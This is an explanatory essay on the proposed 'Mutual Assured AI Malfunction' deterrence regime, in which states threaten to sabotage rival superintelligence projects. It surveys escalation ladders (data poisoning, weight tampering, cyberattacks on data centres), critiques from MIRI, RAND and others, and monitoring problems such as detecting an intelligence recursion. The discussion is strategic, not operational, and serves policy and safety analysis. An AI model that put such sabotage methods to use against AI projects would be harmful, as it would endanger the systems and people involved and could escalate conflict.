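# Cheap cyber intrusion and the threat of sabotage as a deterrent between AI powers

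## The proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. Under MAIM, any state that tries to win lasting dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, which gives every state a reason not to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Besides deterrence, their strategy includes strengthening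 American industry and keeping AI chips and dangerous capabilities from rogue actors.

Most of the proposed sabotage is digital, so the threat depends largely on how cheaply one state can break into another's computers and how much lasting damage it can do there.

### From a rival's lead to sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could use it for weapons research, cyber operations and military planning. The state might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.

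A rival watching such a project has two outcomes to fear. If the state that builds the superintelligence keeps control of it, the rival is at that state's mercy. If the state loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the rival. Because both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, its leaders can decide that they want the project stopped without first settling whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

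The danger could also arrive quickly through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation. They imagine an AI researcher that works at a hundred times human speed, copied ten thousand times. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible for rivals to close. A recursion is therefore their main candidate for a red line, the act that triggers the threatened response.

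On this account, a rival could stop such a project without great difficulty. Frontier AI depends on very large data centres that foreign intelligence services can locate, on power and cooling equipment that can fail, and on staff whom those services can recruit or blackmail. A state that fears for its survival and has the means to remove the danger will carry out a preventive attack, which is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

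In the last step of the argument, a government considering a bid for dominance foresees the sabotage, concludes that the bid would fail, and holds back. If all the major powers reason this way, the result is a standoff that requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the strategy for the general public, argues that if China were about to reach self-improving superintelligence first, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that it should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do the same if the United States were ahead.

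In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the proposal depends on the leading state, which they take to be the United States, preferring to concede some AI development rather than risk a war with China. A government that expects sabotage can give up its project, but it can also build faster, hide the work, protect it, or threaten to answer sabotage with something worse. The claim that states will sabotage threatening projects therefore needs separate support from the claim that other states will hold back in response. A long record of sabotage would help to support the first claim but might not support the second.

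The argument also concerns gaps between states more than absolute levels of capability. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, concedes that the United States and China would each have less incentive to attack if the gap between them were sure to stay small. A recursion has special status in the argument because it could turn a small gap in time into a large gap in power.

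### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder lists hostile acts from mildest to gravest. Cold War strategists drew up such ladders to think through how a crisis might escalate to nuclear war, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer one for AI. They use the term "maiming attack" for any act by which a state tries to disable or degrade a rival AI project, from covert tampering to a missile strike.

The ladder starts below that, with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders tamper with training data, chip factories or a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), and hackers degrade the training process so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training results are somewhat unpredictable even without interference, so the rival's engineers may blame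 a poor result on bad luck.

Overt cyberattacks are one level above covert sabotage. They might target a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, for example. The victim knows that it has been attacked, but attribution, or establishing who did it, may still be hard. The next level is kinetic attack, the military term for physical force such as missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will probably not need it. The highest level is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

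*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, describes a similar escalation ladder. Its "Threat of Sabotage" regime runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning up to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It allows that countries might actually climb this ladder, or that the threat alone might lead them to police themselves.

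Only the second of these is deterrence, and secrecy makes it harder to achieve. Covert sabotage can slow a project, but a government that does not know it is under attack cannot weigh the attacks when deciding whether to continue. For the lower rungs to deter, the rival must at least know that such attacks are likely, even if it never discovers a particular one.

### Denial, punishment and assurance

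In Schaub's (2009) account of deterrence, the target compares the expected value of defying a threat with that of complying. The deterrer has to make the value of defiance lower than the value of compliance. Deterrence by denial does this by making the forbidden act likely to fail, so the target expects little benefit from it. Deterrence by punishment does it by threatening harm beyond the failure of the act.

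A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance that an AI project succeeds despite sabotage, *B* the value of success to the state that runs it, *K* the further costs that rivals would impose, and *W* the value of complying. The threat deters when

*pB* − *K* < *W*.

Denial lowers *p* and punishment raises *K*. MAIM is mainly a denial threat, since states usually threaten to make a rival's AI project malfunction. Punishment comes in at the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI.

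Deterrence also depends on how much a state gains by complying, which receives less attention but matters just as much. Every deterrent threat contains a promise, which deterrence theorists call assurance, not to attack a rival that complies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to a state, compliance is worth 20, and rivals threaten no punishment beyond sabotage. Sabotage then deters if it cuts the chance of success below one in five. If rivals cannot or will not stop sabotaging a state that complies, so that compliance is worth only 5, sabotage has to cut that chance below one in twenty.

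The promise also needs a boundary that both sides recognise, because a state cannot comply with a demand it cannot identify. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* therefore treats a clearly communicated red line as part of deterrence itself, and doubts that MAIM in its present form meets the conditions for stability.

### The nuclear parallel and the upkeep of MAIM

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, meaning that each side can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a founding text on how military technology affects the chances of peace, Jervis (1978) pointed out that a secure second strike has the same effect as a strong defence, although no defence against nuclear weapons exists. Security becomes relatively easy to achieve, and both sides can have it at once. Neither has to react quickly to the other's new weapons, and neither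 gains by striking first in a crisis.

The superpowers took steps to preserve this mutual vulnerability. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could make war more likely, because a state with a good one might strike first and hope to stop whatever missiles the enemy had left to fire back. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences and stay exposed to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile shields and want an understanding between states not to build them. Their idea has prompted a counterargument in favour of hardening data centres.

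They propose several other measures to keep the standoff steady:

- States should spell out the ladder in advance, so that each knows the other is ready to carry out maiming attacks and does not mistake a cyberattack on an AI project for the opening of a general war. They should also keep large stocks of AI chips away from regimes and groups that such reasoning would not restrain.
- They should enlarge their stock of cyberattacks suited to AI projects, so that they need not resort to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies.
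- They should build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger a city.
- They should use the leverage that the threat gives them to demand inspections, and so learn to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

The comparison with MAD is limited in one important way, because a maiming attack is preventive rather than retaliatory. It comes before the danger has matured, against a state that has so far attacked nobody, while nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already begun. A maiming attack can therefore still prevent disaster after deterrence has failed and the rival has gone ahead, whereas a nuclear second strike comes too late to do so.

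The same difference limits how long a government can delay under MAIM. Under MAD, a government can wait and still be able to retaliate later, but if it waits under MAIM, the rival may finish its project and the government may no longer be able to stop anything. It has to act on a forecast of what the rival is about to possess, and Wildeford and Delaney stress that the stages of AI progress are much less distinct than a missile launch.

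The victim's ability to retaliate, which helps stabilise the nuclear balance, partly carries over to AI sabotage. Sabotaging a state's data centres does not disarm its hackers, so it can usually sabotage the attacker's project in turn. States therefore feel pressure to act early because a rival's project is advancing, much more than because they fear losing their own weapons in a surprise attack. MAIM also does not replace MAD. The states involved remain exposed to each other's nuclear weapons, so any escalation over AI carries a risk of nuclear escalation.

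### A forecast and a recommendation

"MAIM" can refer to either of two claims, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. The descriptive claim is that states will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, will be able to disable it, and will do so or threaten to. The normative claim is that states should preserve this situation, for instance by leaving their own projects exposed to sabotage.

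Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the default, the situation the great powers are already in whether they like it or not, and say that they are describing maiming attacks without advocating them. The summary in Time goes further and advises the United States to make clear that any destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to watch foreign AI programmes more closely. Wildeford and Delaney found the original paper unclear about whether MAIM was a description or a recommendation, and the defender who replied to them agreed that it could have been clearer. On this defender's reading, the paper describes today's AI projects as vulnerable because they need vast, centralised computing power, which states can watch and cripple. It also recommends that states work to keep projects vulnerable as technology changes and they stop being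 so by default.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states will feel the impulse to sabotage a threatening project in any case, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a more modest position than the word "default" suggests. The impulse, and perhaps the sabotage, comes by default, but the other side's restraint has to be built. A world in which states repeatedly sabotage each other's projects while all of them keep racing would fit the descriptive claim about sabotage quite well, though few people would recommend it.

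### Offence, defence and the price of an attack

Scholars of war have long asked what happens when attack becomes easier than defence. Jervis says the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This matters because of what he calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma is more severe when attack has the advantage over defence.

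Jervis divides the balance between attack and defence into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The answer mostly governs arms races. The second is whether a state does better, with the forces it already has, to strike first or to absorb the enemy's attack. This determines how dangerous a crisis is. Even mistaken beliefs about the advantage of striking first can make a crisis more dangerous. Before 1914 most European governments thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, which put them under strong pressure to move, although trenches and machine guns in fact gave defence the advantage.

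His other variable is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When they can, peaceful states can recognise each other and arm for defence without alarming anyone.

People often apply these ideas to computers and claim cyber offence dominance, meaning that breaking into and disrupting a computer system costs much less than protecting it. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies at Cornell University, considers the general claim mistaken. Her paper *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) defines the balance between offence and defence as the benefit of offence less its cost, relative to the benefit of defence less its cost. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and why, so the balance exists only for particular operations between particular adversaries.

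Slayton grants that complexity helps the attacker. A large system contains many flaws, and the defender is unlikely to find and repair them all before an attacker finds one. But the defender has full access to its own system, and a well-run organisation can scan for flaws and update its software continually. Slayton attributes much of the seemingly natural advantage of offence to attackers' simple goals and defenders' poor management.

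Whether cyber offence or defence has the advantage remains an open question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects from the literature nine arguments for offence and nine for defence. Theorists also disagree about whether states become steadily worse off as offence grows stronger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. As offence gains strength, their welfare falls and then rises, and they do best when defence is strong and worst somewhere in the middle. The model covers attacks in general, so applying it to the sabotage of AI projects would need a separate argument.

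For MAIM, the benefits in Slayton's formula may matter more than the costs. A state that believes its survival is at stake will do almost anything to stop a rival's project, and the rival may do almost anything to protect it. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Slayton finds that both sides valued the nuclear programme far above what they spent on attacking or defending it. When the stakes are that high, making an attack cheaper changes the great powers' decisions less than making it more effective.

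### Intrusion, effect and the two questions about MAIM

A cyber intrusion can be cheap without being effective, because getting into a system does not by itself cause lasting damage. Slayton argues that breaching information systems is easy and fairly cheap, whereas causing physical damage is hard. A saboteur has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it, and engineers pass on much of that knowledge without writing it down. Obtaining it takes human spies, which is expensive and risky.

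An AI project depends on physical equipment, including chips, cooling and a power supply, and on information, including training data and model weights. An intruder might corrupt the information without touching a machine. How long the damage lasted would depend on backups, spare capacity and how soon the engineers noticed.

There are reasons to think that cheap intrusion both makes MAIM's threat of sabotage more credible and invites escalation.

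A government may hesitate to fire missiles at a nuclear power's data centres, and its rival knows this. A threat of covert or limited cyberattack is more credible because carrying it out is less risky. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Access to a rival's networks can provide both visibility into its AI projects and the capacity to sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that a stable regime requires each side to have enough of both.

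The same facts support the argument that cheap intrusion leads to escalation. States use cheap weapons more often, and each use risks misjudgement. Espionage and preparation for attack look alike inside a network because, as Slayton observes, they differ in intent rather than technique. The spying that MAIM depends on may therefore look to its target like the start of an attack. A defender may also close a secret way into its system at any time, which tempts the attacker to use it while it lasts. Finally, low cost weakens assurance, because a rival that can sabotage at little expense, and with some hope of escaping blame, has less reason to stop when the other side complies.

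In the inequality above, cheap intrusion may lower both *p*, the chance that a project survives sabotage, and *W*, the value of holding back. Only the fall in *p* helps deterrence. If intrusion becomes cheap while lasting effects stay expensive, *p* may hardly fall, and rivals would have many ways to provoke each other without being able to do much to stop a project short of using force.

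## Arguments from deterrence theory about whether the threat is credible

Critics have mostly tested MAIM against conditions that theorists worked out for older kinds of deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from April 2025, lists seven, drawing in part on Michael Mazarr, a scholar of deterrence at the research organisation RAND:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
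2. Rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have a credible capability to carry out the threat.
5. They have a credible will to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target hopes to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI illustrates the list of conditions with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The United States leaves its exact response unclear, but its red line, a large military attack, would be hard to mistake. MIRI judges that MAIM in its present form does worst on the conditions about red lines, and that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered this and several other critiques in September 2025.

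### Where to draw the red line

The main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. MIRI objects that a rival who waits for a recursion is reacting as late as possible. A fleet of AIs writing ordinary software differs little from the same fleet designing its successors, and the latter might produce a decisive advantage before outsiders noticed and responded.

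A government could also approach the line by "salami slicing", which means advancing in steps so small that none justifies a response. AI research lends itself to this because each new model speeds up researchers a little more than the last, so there may be no particular week in which assisted research becomes automated research.

Moving the red line earlier creates other problems. A model that is the best yet at programming is probably also better at AI research, so a ban on progress in AI research would also restrict much ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they keep improving models after the main training ends. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. MIRI would prefer much earlier red lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Rivals could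 monitor these more easily, but such early red lines would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney's December 2025 review of the MAIM debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives a similar example. It is unclear exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew there would be no response.

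Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) would not work. They expect governments to define the threshold more precisely through continuing talks or, if talks fail, to use early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

In both examples, though, the act is easy to see. Engineers notice a blackout and radar picks up a jet, so the only uncertainty is how much the other side will tolerate. With AI research, a rival may be unsure both what the limit is and whether anyone has passed it. The power grid example is also weak evidence, because rivals may have had no reason to attack the grid. Strategic ambiguity is a fairly good answer to the demand for clear communication, but it does very little to solve the problem of monitoring.

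### Seeing a rival's progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips, computing power and data centres are the obvious things to track but poor measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, R1, after spending far less than American developers had on comparable ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

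Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and at many sites at once. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies that develop frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. China can probably monitor its rivals more easily than they can monitor China, because security at Western companies is lax, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate.

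False alarms and missed warnings could both be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. It might also overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late. A state that misses a rival's breakthrough could lose its independence, so a frightened government has reason to attack on weak evidence, and each side knows that the other may be thinking the same way.

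Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed a red line, and its threat to attack at that line is not credible without them. To get inspections in the first place, the state would have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, and rivals would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

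Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it does not show that MAIM meets the condition, because until the inspections exist, states would have to decide whether to attack based on what their spies could find out.

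### What METR needed to see in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently conducted an investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A rival government watching for a recursion would want to know much the same thing, so the investigation gives some idea of how much an outsider has to know.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between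 March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on its own, to the most important parts of model training. By this account, recursive self-improvement had not begun, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life".

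According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public did not see a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

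Anyone relying on public information might have missed the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out. Anthropic's public statements were also an imperfect guide. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

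Even a written threshold can leave people disagreeing about whether it has been met. Anthropic's safety policy says that AI progress has dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence. Two hostile governments would probably find it even harder to agree on a threshold than a company and informed observers do.

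A foreign intelligence service with cheap access to Anthropic's networks might in some respects see more than METR. Test scores, computing records, forecasts and staff messages are all stored on computers, and a spy could read them without redactions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. A government could also assign far more than two or three people to the job.

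But METR could question the people who had produced the data, which a hacker generally cannot do. The target may also have planted false information for spies to find, and Arnold expects states to run disinformation campaigns that understate their progress. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also found that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put the evidence together, so a rival that stole it would be unsure too.

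Cheap espionage would probably reveal that research was accelerating. It might well reveal a recursion, once thousands of AIs were running experiments with hardly any people involved. A government is much less likely to learn from it how many months it has left, and it would have to work that out for every company that might be close.

Arnold also warns in AI Frontiers that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to catch up. Anthropic redacted its evidence because competitors could use it. A state that stole such evidence to watch for a recursion would therefore also help its own AI project, and the victim could not tell whether the theft was meant for monitoring or for catching up.

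### Stopping a project or delaying it

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined developer. Companies monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before it ended and could go back to the last sound copy. Destroying the hardware with malicious code would also be difficult, because a large project may use several kinds of equipment run by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before an attack spread far. MIRI notes that even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach.

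A missile campaign against AI development would have to hit many targets. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a critique of MAIM for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr judged that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this judgement in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, and that attacks on data centres do not undo this progress. As methods improve, developers will need fewer large data centres to get past today's frontier, so deterrence could slow AI for a time but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

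Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are very fragile. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect against all of this would fall behind its competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that MAIM can succeed without preventing superintelligence for ever, because it only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

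Delaying a state can sometimes be enough, because MAIM only has to deny it a decisive lead, which a delay can erase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back eight. It can still build a superintelligence, but it will no longer be first. If each side sets the other back eight months, however, the lead is unchanged. The delay therefore has to exceed the leader's margin plus any delay the leader inflicts in return. Leads grow quickly during a recursion, so sabotage might have to come very early.

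Cheap intrusion may help rivals most by making theft easier. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft requires only intrusion, not the harder task of causing lasting damage. But it may not be an adequate substitute for sabotage. Delaney notes that China has less computing power than the United States and might be unable to compete even with the same models. Theft also doesn't reduce the danger that a state will lose control of its AI, and could increase it by leaving a second state running the same model. And a government confident that it can steal whatever its rival builds has less reason to sabotage anything.

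### The secrecy of cyber weapons

A capability deters only if the target believes in it, but demonstrating a cyber weapon can make it useless. A government can parade a missile or test one publicly and still have others like it. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw the defender has not noticed, or on access an intruder has secretly set up inside the defender's network. A defender who learns of either can fix the flaw or shut the intruder out.

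A government that threatens to ruin a rival's next training run would struggle to prove that it can. If it explains how it would get in, the rival will close off that access. If it gives no details, the rival has reason to discount the warning, because a government with no access could make the same one. A small demonstration attack would probably expose the access it used, and it would prove only that an attack had worked once.

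In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay conclude that states do better to use cyber operations than to threaten them, whereas the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe a choice facing any state with a secret military capability. Revealing the capability may impress a rival in peacetime, but hiding it keeps it useful for war. They argue that a state loses less by revealing a capability when it has other means of doing the same job and when the rival could not easily counter it.

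By this reasoning, cheap intrusion makes cyber threats easier to prove. Revealing a way into a rival's data centre lets the rival close it, but a state with twenty ways in would still have nineteen. A state that can find new flaws quickly can also base its threat on that ability, which the rival cannot remove with a software update. The advantage shrinks if the rival is equally good at finding and repairing its own flaws, or if a single demonstration prompts it to rebuild its defences. Proving access also does not prove that the state can do lasting damage, which the target must believe for the threat to deter it.

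Hendrycks and Khoja avoid much of this difficulty by arguing that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. In their account, states would disrupt a project because they saw it as an imminent danger, and the risk of disruption can deter even if the victim could not identify the culprit. This is largely right for deterrence by denial. In the inequality *pB* − *K* < *W*, a government's estimate of *p*, the chance that its project succeeds, falls if it expects sabotage from anyone. A widespread belief that hackers can get in anywhere could lower that estimate without anybody revealing a particular weapon.

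The victim of anonymous sabotage does not learn what it must do for the sabotage to stop. It may blame the wrong country, or decide that its rivals will attack it whatever it does, in which case it has little reason to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually to communicate their growing discomfort, but a victim can only understand that message if it has some idea who is attacking and why. The summary of the strategy in Time likewise says that the United States must make its position clear to rivals. A state can practise covert denial without attribution or a specific threat, but it cannot bargain through escalation unless the target can at least guess who is responsible.

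### The will to attack

A state that can sabotage its rival may still be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney regard this as the biggest weakness in the threat. They say the 2018 American nuclear posture review declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes would be even more dangerous, and Delaney adds that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that Washington could recognise in flight as non-nuclear.

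The RAND critics doubt that any government would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, partly because AI progress offers no obvious moment to attack. Rivals would also have to attack early, when their evidence was weakest, because a state that had already reached superintelligence could block the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predict scrutiny "verging on paranoia" and perhaps "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage from the earlier critique that Mazarr quotes.

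Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes. Intelligence services and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They think governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. That view might well help an attacker justify the sabotage at home and to its allies. It would do less to protect the attacker from retaliation, which depends on whether the victim shares that view.

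Cheap intrusion makes a worried government more willing to act, because it offers a milder option than firing missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns about projects that can resist cyberattack, and gives the example of a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced AI at a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. With no other way to enforce the red line, the government might consider a missile strike and so risk nuclear war. This could happen even if the defences were imperfect, as long as some rivals lacked the skill to get in or could not do enough damage once inside.

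It is doubtful that hackers can do enough damage even now. The same paper observes that states with leading cyber forces have carried out rather few high-impact cyberattacks, even during wars.

Secrecy may also make an attacker bolder. In a contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Mueller considers how a state could protect its AI projects from attack. Threats of punishment work poorly against covert methods such as hacking, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The difficulty of attribution makes covert sabotage more likely but, for the reasons given above, less useful as a signal.

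Governments are therefore likely to be most willing to carry out the attacks that harm a project least. A reader who commented on Delaney's review estimated a chance of about 95 percent that China would resort to milder sabotage and about 20 percent that it would attempt direct strikes. Cheaper intrusion mostly adds mild attacks, which this reader already thought almost certain. To make the threat of stopping a project much more believable, states would need a cyberattack that caused lasting damage without seeming likely to start a war.

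### What the target stands to gain

MIRI argues that the high stakes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe weaken their proposal. A state that expects to win or lose everything will put up with a good deal of delay and expense, so sabotage alone may not deter it. Its rivals would then also have to threaten to punish it by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

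Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, also argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts development itself or suffers a maiming attack, so it might as well carry on and hope for the best. On this argument, both the value of complying (*W*) and the extra costs of defiance (*K*) in the inequality are about zero. No amount of sabotage could then deter the state, because any chance of success would be better than none.

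A failed attempt to build superintelligence wastes a great deal of money and may start a conflict, so a state has something to lose by trying. A state that holds back keeps its ordinary AI industry, and if its rivals hold back too, it need not fear their superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would prefer such mutual restraint to an all-out race. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would leave less for research and confirm its rivals' suspicions. But the value of holding back depends on assurance that a state that does so won't be sabotaged anyway, and cheap intrusion weakens that assurance.

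Governments may not weigh these things rationally. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might abandon a project that would probably fail, even if the potential gain justified the risk in theory. Fear, ambition or domestic pressure could instead lead them to continue. A government might also let private companies continue because it worried that any interference would make it lose the race.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that the prize is so large. He argues that advanced AI will not enable a "splendid first strike", a surprise attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defence against those weapons. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody could test a plan for either under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks,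 or find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja disagree. They think a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, and they are more concerned with how quickly it could develop one new weapon after another than with any particular weapon. Mazarr, whose view is closer to Fearon's, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and very unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state absolute power over the rest.

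If Fearon is right, success is worth less to the state that is racing, so a weaker threat is enough to deter it. But its rivals would also have less to fear from losing, and so less reason to risk a war to avoid losing. The effect on rivals is the more serious problem for MAIM, which assumes that states will see another's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. A government that expected a disarming strike could attack for the same reasons whether or not its expectation was correct.

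### Delaney's estimate

Delaney turns these arguments into a single number. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and divides the descriptive claim of MAIM into three premises:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out maiming attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
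- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 25 percent.

Delaney multiplies the figures on the assumption that the premises are "largely independent", but the calculation does not require independence. He states the second premise as conditional on the first, and the third as conditional on both, so the product is the probability that all three hold, however closely they are connected. Independence would matter only if each figure were an estimate of its premise taken alone. Without independence, the probability of all three could then be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

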